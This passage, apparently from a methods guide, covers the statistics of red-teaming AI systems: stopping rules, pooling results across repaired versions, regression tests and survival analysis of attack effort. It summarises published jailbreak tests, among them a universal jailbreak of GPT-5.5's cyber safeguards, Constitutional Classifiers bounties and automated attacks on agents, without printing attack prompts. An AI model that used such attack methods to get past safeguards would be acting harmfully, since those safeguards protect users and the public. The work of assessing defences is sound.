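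A Bayesian starts with a probability for each possible rate, the *prior*, and uses the likelihoods to turn it into a *posterior*, the probability after seeing the results. The factor of 30 cancels here too, so the stopping rule does not affect the posterior. A Bayesian who considered all rates equally probable before the test would now give an 83% probability that the true rate is below 10%, and a 95% probability that it is below 14.4%.

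The standard example goes back to Lindley and Phillips (1976), *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*. In its usual form, someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. If the person planned 12 tosses, the p-value for a fair coin against one that favours heads is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is 0.033. *The likelihood principle*, a chapter from an online textbook, points out that a frequentist using the 5% level reaches different conclusions under the two plans, while a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion under both.

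#### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

Berger and Wolpert argue that the likelihood principle follows from ideas most people already accept. Suppose a chemist tosses a coin to decide whether to send a sample to a laboratory in New York or to an equally good one in California. If the sample goes to New York, it would be odd to analyse the result differently because of what California might have found. The statistician Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that the principle follows from two assumptions: that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant, and that a summary which keeps all the information about the unknown quantity can replace the full data.

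They also argue that, in practice, experiments end because the money runs out, the data look convincing or the experimenter has another engagement. If the experimenter died without recording the stopping rule, a frequentist would have to guess it before analysing good data. Even a careful frequentist who gets convincing results before the planned end must either continue a test that now seems pointless or stop and lose the error guarantee. A red team whose schedule depends on a product launch will recognise both problems.

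Their mathematical argument also starts with a coin toss, which a developer uses to choose between a plan to run 30 campaigns and a plan to stop at the first success. Either plan can produce 29 failures followed by a success, with the same probability. Suppose the developer would estimate the success rate from this record as 3.3% under one plan and 1.7% under the other. If it reported the midpoint, 2.5%, in both cases, its average squared error would be lower whatever the true rate is. Letting the stopping rule change the estimate therefore makes it worse on average, by a standard that frequentists themselves use.

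They are not worried by the bias in the raw rate because they doubt that estimates should be judged by whether they are unbiased. The unbiased estimate for r = 1 is useless, which gives their view some support.

#### The case for counting it

In *How to Tell What's True about Statistical Inference*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) replies that a stopping rule affects how easily a test can produce a misleading result. She considers an experimenter who tests a true hypothesis after every observation and stops at the first result that would be significant at the 5% level if the sample size had been fixed in advance. The chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is 19% within 10 observations, 32% within 50 and 37.5% within 100, and it reaches 100% with no limit on the number of observations. Anyone who ignores the stopping rule must interpret the final data as if the experimenter had planned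 that sample size.

By Mayo's (2004) own standard, *severity*, a test gives good evidence that an error is absent if it would very probably have detected the error and did not. The claim that fewer than 10% of campaigns succeed has passed a fairly severe test if the rule was to stop at the first success, because a true rate of 10% would have ended the test before campaign 30 in 95.3% of cases. If 30 campaigns were planned, the test was less severe, because a 10% rate would have produced a worse result, meaning two or more successes, in only 81.6% of cases.

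Mayo argues that a stopping rule determines what a procedure can detect, which is a fact about the procedure. She is answering defenders of the likelihood principle, who often object that the rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head. In her 2025 blog post *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, she adds that the rule matters before the data arrive, for controlling errors, and afterwards, for judging how well the test supports the conclusion.

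Mayo also objects that the likelihood principle doesn't stop people from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. Suppose someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled pack. This draw is 52 times as probable if every card is the ace of diamonds as it is if the pack is normal, and a similar hypothesis would fit any other card equally well. The statistician Richard Royall, a defender of likelihood methods, accepted this result and said that our low prior belief in trick packs keeps us from concluding that the pack is one. Mayo thinks this relies on the reader's opinions for a safeguard that the test should have provided.

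#### How much the dispute matters here

Statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether stopping rules matter. At a meeting in 1959, the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage recalled that when George Barnard told him in 1952 that they were irrelevant, he thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could propose something so wrong. By the time of the meeting, Savage could hardly believe that anyone still resisted the idea, but Barnard announced there that he no longer accepted it in general. The argument continues in Mayo (2025), which criticises tests based on Bayes factors, a Bayesian form of likelihood ratio, and quotes defenders who agree that these tests are insensitive to optional stopping. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether this insensitivity is a fault.

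Part of the disagreement is about which question to answer. At the 1959 meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), David Cox suggested that Bayesians avoid depending on the stopping rule by answering a somewhat different question from the usual one. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, similarly distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. A developer deciding about one system wants to know how probable a high success rate is, given all its evidence. A regulator that reads reports from many developers also wants to know how often their procedures would pass an unacceptable system. The p-value of 0.047 helps with the regulator's question, but it does not mean there is a 4.7% chance that the true rate is 10% or more.

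The Bayesian answer also has a weak point, the prior. Lindley (2000) argues that people who start with different priors usually come to agree as data accumulate, but thirty campaigns are not much data. A Bayesian who starts with all rates equally probable ends up with an 83% probability that the rate is below 10%. Counting 20 clean campaigns against a similar system as if they had been run against this one raises that probability to 97%. A developer that wants to pass can thus gain as much from a convenient prior as from a convenient stopping rule. Some Bayesians do take partial account of the stopping rule, by using "default" priors that depend on the design of the experiment. Mayo quotes a textbook whose authors accept that this violates the likelihood principle to some extent.

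Both sides can accept the likelihood ratio when the developer chooses two exact rates before testing. The guarantee behind e-processes then limits how often the results will strongly favour the wrong rate, whatever the stopping rule. Savage used this fact to defend his position. Mayo points out that the protection weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. According to a 1963 result that she cites, a Bayesian who gives two hypotheses equal prior probability will end up giving the true one a probability of 5% or less in at most 5.3% of tests. With 11 hypotheses, the limit rises to 52.6%.

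#### When a Bayesian also needs the stopping rule

The likelihood principle allows analysts to ignore the reason for stopping, but not to leave out results. Suppose developer B had never repaired its system and 15% of campaigns kept succeeding. Its rule of stopping after 20 clean campaigns in a row would still end every test eventually. A test would take 165 campaigns on average, of which about 25 would succeed. A Bayesian who saw all of them would estimate a rate near 15%. Someone who saw only the last 20 would always calculate an upper bound of 13.9%, which is below the true rate.

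A stopping rule also matters to Bayesians if it contains information about the success rate that the recorded results don't. Berger and Wolpert call such a rule *informative*, and consider such rules rare when the experimenter records everything relevant. Red-teaming could easily be an exception. If a developer sees that a campaign is close to success and ends the test before it finishes, the log will show a run of failures and a stop. The decision to stop gives more information about the system than those failures do. Under Berger and Wolpert's advice, the developer should include the unfinished campaign, and how far it got, in the data.

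### What both kinds of reader need

A Bayesian reader needs the outcome of every campaign against the system, including any test the developer regards as a rehearsal. A frequentist reader also needs the order of the outcomes, the stopping rule and the date the developer wrote it down, and, for a staged test, the ranking of results. Any posterior should come with its prior. For the example, a line of 30 zeros and ones and two or three sentences would be enough to report all this.

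The report should also give the actual reason for stopping, because testing often doesn't go as planned. If the budget ran out after 30 campaigns for reasons unconnected with the results, a frequentist can reasonably analyze the data as if 30 had been the planned number. If the team stopped because the results looked good, that analysis is not valid, and the report should say so.

When nobody recorded the stopping rule, a reader could calculate both bounds in the example, 9.8% and 14.9%, but should not rely on the lower one. A developer that expects its plans to change can avoid this problem by using the running upper bound described earlier. With the same 2% bet, chosen before testing, that bound had already fallen to 11.6% after the 29 clean campaigns, and it stays valid after the success in the 30th, regardless of why the developer stopped.

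## Combining results when the system changed between stages

Developer B's attackers succeeded in campaigns 11, 25 and 40, and B repaired its system each time. The methods in the last section can't be applied to all these campaigns as one series, because they assume that every campaign had the same chance of success. A success rate applies to one version of a system and one kind of attacker. A repair changes the rate by an unknown amount, which may be zero, so B can use campaigns against the old version as evidence about the new one only by making an assumption about the repair. Without one, B has to restart its count of campaigns after each repair.

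### The same totals in opposite orders

Suppose a developer runs three stages of 20 campaigns. Attackers succeed three times against version 1 and once against version 2, and the developer repairs the system after each of those stages. Nobody succeeds against version 3. Another developer makes no repairs but hires stronger attackers for each stage, and they succeed zero, one and three times. The table shows the successes, with 95% upper bounds in brackets.

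| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All 60 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs between stages | 3 (34.4%) | 1 (21.6%) | 0 (13.9%) | 4 (14.6%) |
| No repairs, stronger attackers each time | 0 (13.9%) | 1 (21.6%) | 3 (34.4%) | 4 (14.6%) |

The developer that made repairs will release version 3, which has faced 20 campaigns and has a bound of 13.9%. Pooling all 60 campaigns gives a bound of 14.6%, but that figure applies only to a system that stayed the same throughout, and this one changed. The two bounds are close only by coincidence. If the successes had been eight, four and zero across the three versions, the bound for version 3 would still be 13.9%, but the pooled bound would be about 30%.

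The developer that made no repairs tested the same system in all 60 campaigns, but its pooled bound is also misleading because it describes an average over weak, middling and strong attackers. The strongest group succeeded in three of 20 campaigns, which gives a bound of 34.4%. A regulator worried about determined attackers should use that figure, though later attackers may be stronger than even this group.

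The fall from three successes to none is weak evidence that the repairs worked. If the repairs had done nothing and the attackers had been equally skilled throughout, at least three of the four successes would have come in the first stage about 10% of the time. The attackers might also have run out of ideas. In real projects the system and the attackers often change together, and readers can't separate the two effects using the totals.

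To test whether the repairs made the system harder to break, the developer can have the stage 3 attackers also run some campaigns against version 1, without telling them which version they are attacking. If they often break version 1 and never break version 3, the repairs are the likely reason. The campaigns against version 1 also serve as a positive control.

### Retesting until a stage is clean

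A developer that keeps repairing and retesting a system will probably get a clean stage eventually, meaning one in which no campaign succeeds, even if the repairs are useless. If each campaign has a 10% chance of success and the repairs don't change that, a stage of 20 campaigns has a 12% chance of being clean. The chance of at least one clean stage is 48% over five stages and 73% over ten. Littlewood and Wright (1997) make the same point about computer programs in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. A program tested often enough in the same way will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate, even if nobody fixes a fault.

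If the repairs had no effect and the true rate stayed at 10%, developer B's rule of stopping after 20 clean campaigns in a row would still end the test within 60 campaigns 55% of the time. B's record would therefore be unsurprising even if the system had never improved.

The 13.9% bound for B's final version is still correct in a narrow sense, but B was going to report whichever version had 20 clean campaigns. If campaigns succeeded 13.9% of the time against each of its four versions, the chance that at least one version would have 20 clean campaigns was 18.5%, rather than the 5% for a single version. B's result should therefore be treated as weaker evidence than 20 clean campaigns that a developer planned in advance for a single version.

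A developer that expects to make repairs can allow for them by testing each new version with more campaigns. To support the claim that fewer than 10% of campaigns succeed, version 1 would have to withstand 36 campaigns, version 2 42, version 3 49 and version 4 55. If 10% of campaigns against a version succeed, it has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the first of these tests, and this limit halves with each new version. The chance of ever passing an unacceptable version therefore stays below 5%, however many repairs the developer makes.

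This schedule requires no assumption about what the repairs do, so it is valid even if some of them make the system worse. Under this schedule, B's test fell short because version 4 would have needed 35 more clean campaigns.

### How much a repair can change

The effect of a repair depends on how many attack methods work and how often attackers use each one. Two systems might each have an attack success rate of 10%. In the first, a single method accounts for eight percentage points, so a repair that blocks it could reduce the rate to 2%. In the second, 50 methods account for 0.2 points each, so blocking three of them would only reduce the rate to 9.4%. A developer that has seen only three successful attacks may not know which kind of system it has.

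Even the reduction to 2% assumes that attackers who would have used the blocked method fail. Some of them would try another method, so the rate would fall by less.

Software testers face a similar problem. Littlewood and Wright cite a 1984 study as part of the limited evidence on how much individual faults contribute to a program's failures. The contributions varied by several orders of magnitude and could be very small. A programmer who fixes a fault therefore can't assume the program is now much more reliable.

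Repairing ordinary software can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Wright point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. Retraining a model or changing a filter carries the same risk, since the change may affect requests that nobody had in mind.

### What earlier stages can contribute

A developer that is willing to make an assumption about its repairs can use some of the earlier results. For the sequence of three, one and zero successes, the possibilities include these:

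| Assumption | Campaigns used | Result for version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 against version 3 | Upper bound of 13.9% |
| The repairs changed nothing | All 60 | Upper bound of 14.6% |
| The last repair did not raise the success rate | 40 against versions 2 and 3 | Upper bound of 11.3% |
| Each repair cut the rate by the same factor | All 60, as a trend | Estimate of 0.8% |

If the last repair left version 3 at least as hard to attack as version 2, counting the campaigns against version 2 as campaigns against version 3 can only overstate the success rate, so the upper bound calculated from both stages is valid. The developer has to decide which stages to include before it sees the results. Otherwise it could calculate the bound for every combination and report the lowest.

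The assumption that an update did no harm is most useful when the update is small and the stages before and after it had no successful attacks. If each stage had 20 attempts and no successes, combining them would give an upper bound of 7.2% on the success rate, compared with 13.9% for the later stage alone. The developer should explain why it believes the update did no harm, without relying on the clean result.

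#### Reliability growth models

Software engineers sometimes go further and fit a curve to the failures that testers find as programmers remove faults. These *reliability growth models* use the trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is. A simple version for red-teaming would assume that every repair reduces the success rate by the same factor. Fitting it to three, one and zero successes gives rates of about 16%, 3.5% and 0.8%.

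Almost all of the difference between the 0.8% estimate for version 3 and the 13.9% bound comes from the assumed shape of the curve. If the last stage had contained one success instead of none, the estimate would have been 3.8%, nearly five times as high.

The curve also depends on testing staying equally demanding. If the attackers get tired, they succeed less often, and the model attributes the drop to the repairs. If they get better, as in the sequence of zero, one and three, the same model would show the system getting worse even though nobody had changed it. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific methods can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. A developer might use a growth curve to decide when another round of repairs is worth the effort, but it would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

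### Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules

Littlewood and Wright looked for a more cautious way to use earlier results. Their problem came from software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The company that owned the reactor offered to show the regulator that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 *demands* (situations that require a shutdown). The company had a simulator that could generate realistic demands at random. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,602 of them in a row without failing.

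If the software failed, programmers would have to fix the fault. One proposal was then to treat the software as new and set it the same test of 4,602 demands. This ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software may be poor. The proposal appears cautious because it also gives no credit for the demands that the software handled before it failed.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep a running total. The software needs 6,635 demands in all after one failure, 8,402 after two, and 10,041 after three. Software that fails on demand 1,000 must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing, which is harder than the original test. If it fails on demand 4,602, just as it was about to pass, it needs only 2,033 more.

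Littlewood and Wright consider this second result too generous and recommend a requirement based on how the software will perform in future instead. For example, the regulator could require an 82% chance that the software will handle the next 1,000 demands without failing. Completing 4,602 demands without a failure is enough to meet that requirement too. After one failure, however, the total number of demands needed rises to 9,681, so software that failed on demand 4,602 would need 5,079 more. They prove that, with this kind of requirement, every failure makes the next test longer than the previous one, however late the failure comes.

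#### The rules applied to campaigns

Both kinds of requirement can be adapted to red-teaming. The table gives the total number of campaigns, including successful ones, that a system would need to meet two example requirements. The first is a 95% upper bound below 10%. The second is an 80% chance that the next five campaigns will all fail, if the developer considered all success rates equally likely before testing.

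| Successful attacks so far | Total for a bound below 10% | Total for an 80% chance that the next five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 19 |
| 1 | 46 | 42 |
| 2 | 61 | 65 |
| 3 | 76 | 88 |
| 4 | 89 | 111 |

Developer B had three successful attacks, the last of them in campaign 40. To meet the 10% requirement, it would have needed 76 campaigns in total, so its final version would have had to go 36 campaigns without a successful attack instead of 20. To meet the other requirement, the final version would have had to go 48. The developer with three, one and zero successful attacks had four by the end of its second stage. Its version 3 would have needed 49 campaigns without a successful attack to meet the 10% requirement and 71 to meet the other.

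A developer who checks the ordinary bound after every campaign would stop at the totals in the middle column, so a bad system gets several chances to pass. If repairs do nothing and the true rate is 10%, a developer who follows the column until the fifth success will pass the system 11.5% of the time. This is still much better than the 21.4% that would result from running up to five tests of 29 campaigns, starting a new one after each success. Littlewood and Wright's argument is Bayesian, so they don't promise a false pass rate of 5%.

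Their rules also assume that repairs change nothing. They defend this as cautious because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. But they admit it isn't cautious enough, because it ignores harmful fixes, which they say would be difficult to model. A developer that can't rule out a harmful repair would be safer with the lengthening schedule of 36, 42, 49 and 55 campaigns.

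The two kinds of testing also differ in a way that no stopping rule can change. The reactor company could generate demands like those the software would meet in use, but a red team can't draw its campaigns at random from all future attacks.

### Rerunning known attacks and searching for new ones

After a repair, developers usually rerun the attacks that worked before, which software engineers call *regression testing*. If all four successful attacks from the earlier example now fail, the developer has good evidence that its repairs block them. But it can't add four clean campaigns to its total, because it designed the repairs to stop those attacks.

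Even the narrower conclusion may need more than one rerun per attack, because a model can respond differently each time. An attack that works one time in five will fail on a single rerun 80% of the time, even if nothing was repaired. The chance that every rerun fails drops below 5% only at 14 reruns. The developer should also try variations of the attack, in case the repair stops only the original wording.

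A search for new attacks needs attackers who are free to change their approach. Only this kind of testing can support a bound on how often future campaigns will succeed.

#### GPT-5.5

Published accounts often contain more about known attacks than about new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model's cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. With six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem.

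The jailbreak shows that the configuration AISI attacked could be jailbroken. AISI's work counts as zero campaigns against the final configuration, so the upper bound for that configuration is 100%. The updates may well have worked, but this test provides no independent evidence that they did.

OpenAI also commissioned separate campaigns by outside experts. It reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns, and reports something similar for biological misuse. In the biological tests, sustained work by experts could get past the model's own refusals, but a separate classifier caught the relevant attacks. These results are useful for known attacks, but neither statement gives the number of new campaigns run against the final configuration, so they don't bound the rate at which such campaigns would succeed.

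OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduced, fixed and retested jailbreaks as people reported them, and spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The processor time measures how hard OpenAI searched, but it can't replace the number of independent trials needed to calculate a bound.

#### GPT-6 Astra

Old attacks can also distort comparisons between models, because a set of attacks that worked on earlier models will favour a newer one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't give the source of the requests.

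Suppose two models each resist 900 of the same 1,000 attacks, and whether an attack beats one is independent of whether it beats the other. A tester then uses the 100 attacks that beat the older model as a benchmark. The older model resists none of them and the newer one resists about 90, so the benchmark shows a large improvement even though the two models are equally strong.

Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models had written the prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expects lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not connect this set with the figures of 91.5% and 59%. If they do come from it, some of the 32.5-point difference results from how the prompts were chosen, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

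As a precaution with the fixed set, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker model that had produced none of Astra's training data. This helps to show that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing prompts that target earlier models.

OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers are better evidence about new attacks. These attackers were quite different from those used in training, and they could read Astra's answers and change their strategy over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models in these tests too. OpenAI ran both kinds of test without its production safeguards, so the results apply to the model alone rather than the complete system that people use.

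### Changes that loosen the safeguards

A system may change between stages for reasons other than repair. Anthropic first tested the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers in a bounty with 183 participants. None found a universal jailbreak for all ten prohibited queries. This result applies to a prototype that Anthropic considered impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

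Anthropic then revised the filters to refuse fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, 4.4% of attacks succeeded against the revised version, compared with 86% against a model without the filters. A public challenge in February 2025 also tested the revised version. Four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Treating the clean bounty as evidence about the revised filters would have been a mistake. The revision was meant to let more requests through, so it is hard to justify assuming that it did no harm. The later success doesn't prove that the revision caused a weakness either, since the challenge had different participants and questions.

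*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests another version of the system, with its own bounty and target queries. The clean result from the prototype doesn't lower the bound for the new version, and the 2025 jailbreak doesn't show that the new version is weak. Rerunning that jailbreak would still be a sensible regression test.

### A controlled repair

Automated attackers allow much more controlled tests of a repair. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used one language model to attack another, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The attacking model built prompts by combining components from a fixed set and learned which ones worked. They recorded weaknesses in 63.5% of attempts. They used the results to retrain first the reward model, which scores answers during training, and then the target model. When they repeated the search on the repaired system, the rate was 4.3%.

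By default, the search ends after 4,000 discoveries or 15,000 attempts. At a rate of 63.5%, 4,000 discoveries take about 6,300 attempts. Liang and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made in the second round, but even 100 would have been enough to show that the rate had fallen. Chance could plausibly explain a fall from three successes in 20 campaigns to none, but not the fall in the discovery rate.

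They interpret the fall as evidence that one round of repair removed the vast majority of discoverable weaknesses. That is reasonable if "discoverable" means discoverable by this attacker. The second search used new prompts from the same kind of generator that had supplied the training data, so it was a harder test than rerunning known attacks but an easier one than facing attackers with different methods.

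Results on other people's test sets support this narrower reading. The share of responses that the judge did not rate as completely safe fell from 25% to 5% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 21% to 3% on StrongREJECT, another public set. These fivefold and sevenfold reductions are large, but smaller than the nearly fifteenfold reduction for the search that supplied the training data. Liang and colleagues also say that their method covers only single exchanges in text and isn't designed to defend against some specialised jailbreak techniques.

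The remaining 4.3% is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, 16 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. But the judge may have wrongly labeled some of the remaining discoveries "unsafe". Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its "unsafe" labels in a sample from the discovery phase, but real successes were common then, so the same check on the repaired system might have given a lower figure.

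A repair can also improve the results by making the system refuse more requests of every kind. In this experiment, wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%. When Liang and colleagues left out the training data meant to prevent such refusals, the rate was 19%, and the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT was 99% instead of 97%. Someone who saw only the attack results would have preferred the repair without that data. A developer that reports successive versions should therefore give the rate of wrongful refusals for each, measured on the same harmless requests.

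## Reporting attack effort and time to the first success

The methods so far count a campaign as a success or a failure, whether it lasted ten minutes or three weeks. But many safety claims are about time. A developer might say that attackers spent 1,000 hours on its system without success, but readers can't interpret that figure unless they know who the attackers were, what resources they had and how they divided the hours.

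### What 1,000 hours can mean

Suppose a team of five works together for a total of 1,000 hours. In another test, 100 people work separately for ten hours each. Nobody succeeds in either. The team ran one campaign, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of campaigns like it is 95%. The 100 people ran 100 campaigns, so their bound is 3.0%, but it applies only to ten-hour campaigns.

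The two tests would be equivalent if every hour had the same chance of success, regardless of who was attacking and what they had already tried. The bound would then be about 0.3% per hour in both tests, or 3% for a ten-hour campaign and 26% for a 100-hour one. Real attackers rarely fit this assumption, and the two tests are suited to finding different weaknesses.

If one attacker in 20 knows something that would break the system within ten hours, a group of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including such a person, but a team of five has only a 23% chance. If instead any competent team could break the system after 200 hours of building tools, the team of five would succeed and the 100 people would all stop too early. A report should therefore give the hours for every campaign as well as the total.

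An attacker's level of access to a model can matter more than the hours they spend. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, took much less time to break than well-defended closed models. Pay also affects how long people persist. If a bounty pays only for a complete universal jailbreak, someone who has answered three of ten questions and sees no way to answer the rest has little reason to continue. Tools and prior knowledge can save an attacker days of work that the reported time doesn't include.

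### Time to the first success

*Survival analysis* is the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. In red-teaming, the first successful attack in a campaign takes the place of the patient's death. A campaign that ends without a success is *censored*, which means we know only that success would have taken longer than the time spent.

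Here are eight invented campaigns against one unchanged system, each with a limit of 40 hours. Three of them are censored.

| Campaign | Hours | How it ended | Campaigns that lasted at least this long | Survival curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Success | 8 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 8 | Success | 7 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | Attacker moved to another project | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 14 | Success | 5 | 60% |
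| 5 | 20 | Success | 4 | 45% |
| 6 | 30 | Success | 3 | 30% |
| 7 | 40 | Time limit | 2 | 30% |
| 8 | 40 | Time limit | 2 | 30% |

The *survival curve* gives the estimated share of campaigns that would not yet have succeeded after a given time. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier method, which starts at 100% and, at each success, multiplies by the fraction of campaigns still running that did not succeed at that point. Five campaigns lasted at least 14 hours and one succeeded then, so the curve falls from 75% to four-fifths of that, or 60%. Campaign 3 counts in the calculation until it ends at hour 12. Dividing five successes by eight campaigns would ignore its early end and give a 40-hour success rate of 62.5%. The curve gives 70% because it accounts for the possibility that campaign 3 might have succeeded later.

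The five successful campaigns took 15.4 hours on average. This underestimates how long attackers need, because it leaves out the 92 hours that the other three attackers spent without success. We can't calculate the ordinary average for all eight because we don't know how much longer campaigns 7 and 8 would have needed. The *restricted mean* avoids this problem by averaging the time without a success only up to a fixed limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit, which is 23.2 hours for a limit of 40 hours.

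Averaging only the successes can make an improvement look like a deterioration. Suppose a repair means that campaigns 4, 5 and 6 would all run for 40 hours without success. The only remaining successes took 5 and 8 hours, so the average falls from 15.4 hours to 6.5, although the system has become harder to break. The restricted mean rises from 23.2 hours to 31.6.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that attackers who stop early had the same prospects as those who continued. That is reasonable if the attacker in campaign 3 left because of a staffing decision, but not if they left because they had run out of ideas. The developer can calculate the two extremes. The restricted mean is 21.1 hours if campaign 3 would have succeeded immediately after hour 12, and 24.6 hours if it would have continued to the limit without success. The range is narrow because only one campaign stopped early. It would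 be much wider for a bounty that most participants quit after an evening.

Eight campaigns also leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard 95% interval for the share of campaigns still without a success after 40 hours runs from 4% to 63%.

### Discovery curves for AI agents

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, applied these methods to automated attacks on AI agents, models that can use tools such as a browser or a file system. They used 44 harmful tasks from the public benchmark AgentHarm, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 test cases. For each case, one language model wrote up to ten attack strategies and another tried them in turn, with at most ten exchanges per strategy. Other models judged the replies. Testing on each case stopped at the first success or after the tenth strategy.

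In this experiment, "time" is the number of strategies tried. Talokar and colleagues plot a *discovery curve*, which is the survival curve turned upside down, and summarise it with Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, the average score over all cases. A case scores 10 if the first strategy succeeds, 1 if the tenth is the first to succeed, and 0 if none does. If half the cases are jailbroken within ten strategies, the attack success rate is 50%, but the average score could be as high as 5 if every success came on the first strategy, or as low as 0.5 if every success came on the tenth.

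In English, the attacks succeeded within ten strategies in 85% of cases for Qwen3-Next, about 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five models ranked in the same order at different numbers of strategies, so the curves mostly confirmed what the final success rates showed. The curves would be more useful if two of them crossed, because which model was safer would then depend on how many strategies attackers tried.

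No case was censored before the tenth strategy, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of cases broken so far. The analysis treats the 176 cases as independent, although each task appears in four wordings. If the correlation between wordings of the same task were 0.5, the correction for families of prompts would leave about 70 effective cases, and the paper's intervals around the curves would be too narrow.

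Talokar and colleagues also used survival analysis to compare languages. The *hazard* is the chance that the next strategy succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. A *hazard ratio* divides the hazard in one language by the hazard in English. They compared languages within each task so that hard tasks wouldn't distort the ratio. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, so attacks were less likely to succeed at each step in Telugu than in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, so attacks were more likely to succeed in Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. These mixed results contrast with earlier work, which found chatbots easier to break in languages with less training data.

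An attacker can also switch languages. GPT-5.1 failed in at least one of seven languages in 77% of cases, compared with 44% in English alone. But using seven languages gave the attacker up to 70 conversations per case instead of ten, so some of the increase probably comes from the extra tries. A comparison with 70 English strategies would be needed to separate the effect of the extra tries from the effect of switching languages.

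The experiment also suggests which attackers' skills a report should describe. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the models that conducted and judged the conversations with weaker ones, an average score for harmful task completion changed by less than three percentage points. When they also replaced the model that planned the strategies, the score fell from 69.7% to 58.8%. Human teams may work differently, but a report that describes the people who conduct the conversations should also describe whoever plans the attacks.

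### How testers count hours

Human hours usually have to be estimated, whereas a program can count its strategies exactly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the bounty in which Anthropic first tested those filters. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten prohibited queries a participant got answered. From usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, they estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

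The upper end of that interval is 2.3 times the lower end, even though Anthropic ran the service and had the logs. Logs record when someone sends a query, but not the hours they spend reading, planning or trying ideas on another model. Participants know about those hours but may misremember or exaggerate them. The paper's summary gives a cautious figure of "over 3,000 estimated hours", close to the lower end.

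If we again assume that every hour has the same chance of success, T hours without a success support the claim, at the 95% level, that a success takes more than T/3 hours on average. This bound is about 1,580 hours for the central estimate of T but 1,080 for the lower end. A developer making a claim about effort should use the lower figure.

A bigger problem is that the distribution of the hours is unknown. The central estimate averages 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants. Everyone might have worked about that long, or 20 people might have worked 150 hours each while the other 163 averaged fewer than 11. These two patterns support different claims about attackers who persist for a month.

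The time to the first success also depends on what counts as a success. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to an error in how it had deployed the filters and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the filters, but the time to the first success against the whole system should include it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part. Partial progress is also worth reporting. When Sharma and colleagues required answers about as detailed as those of an unprotected model, the best participant got such answers to six of the ten questions, which suggests that some attackers were closer to succeeding than a count of zero implies.

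Testers could avoid much of this guesswork by asking attackers to log when each working session starts and ends, and to record separately the time they spend building tools. Computing time also needs its own entry, because a program can send 10,000 prompts in the hour a person takes to send 12.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's trends report compares attack times for two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability that worked across biological misuse requests on the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI puts the difference at about 40 times.

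The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours "between model generations". But the increase is based on one test of each of two systems. AISI doesn't name the systems or say that they came from the same developer.

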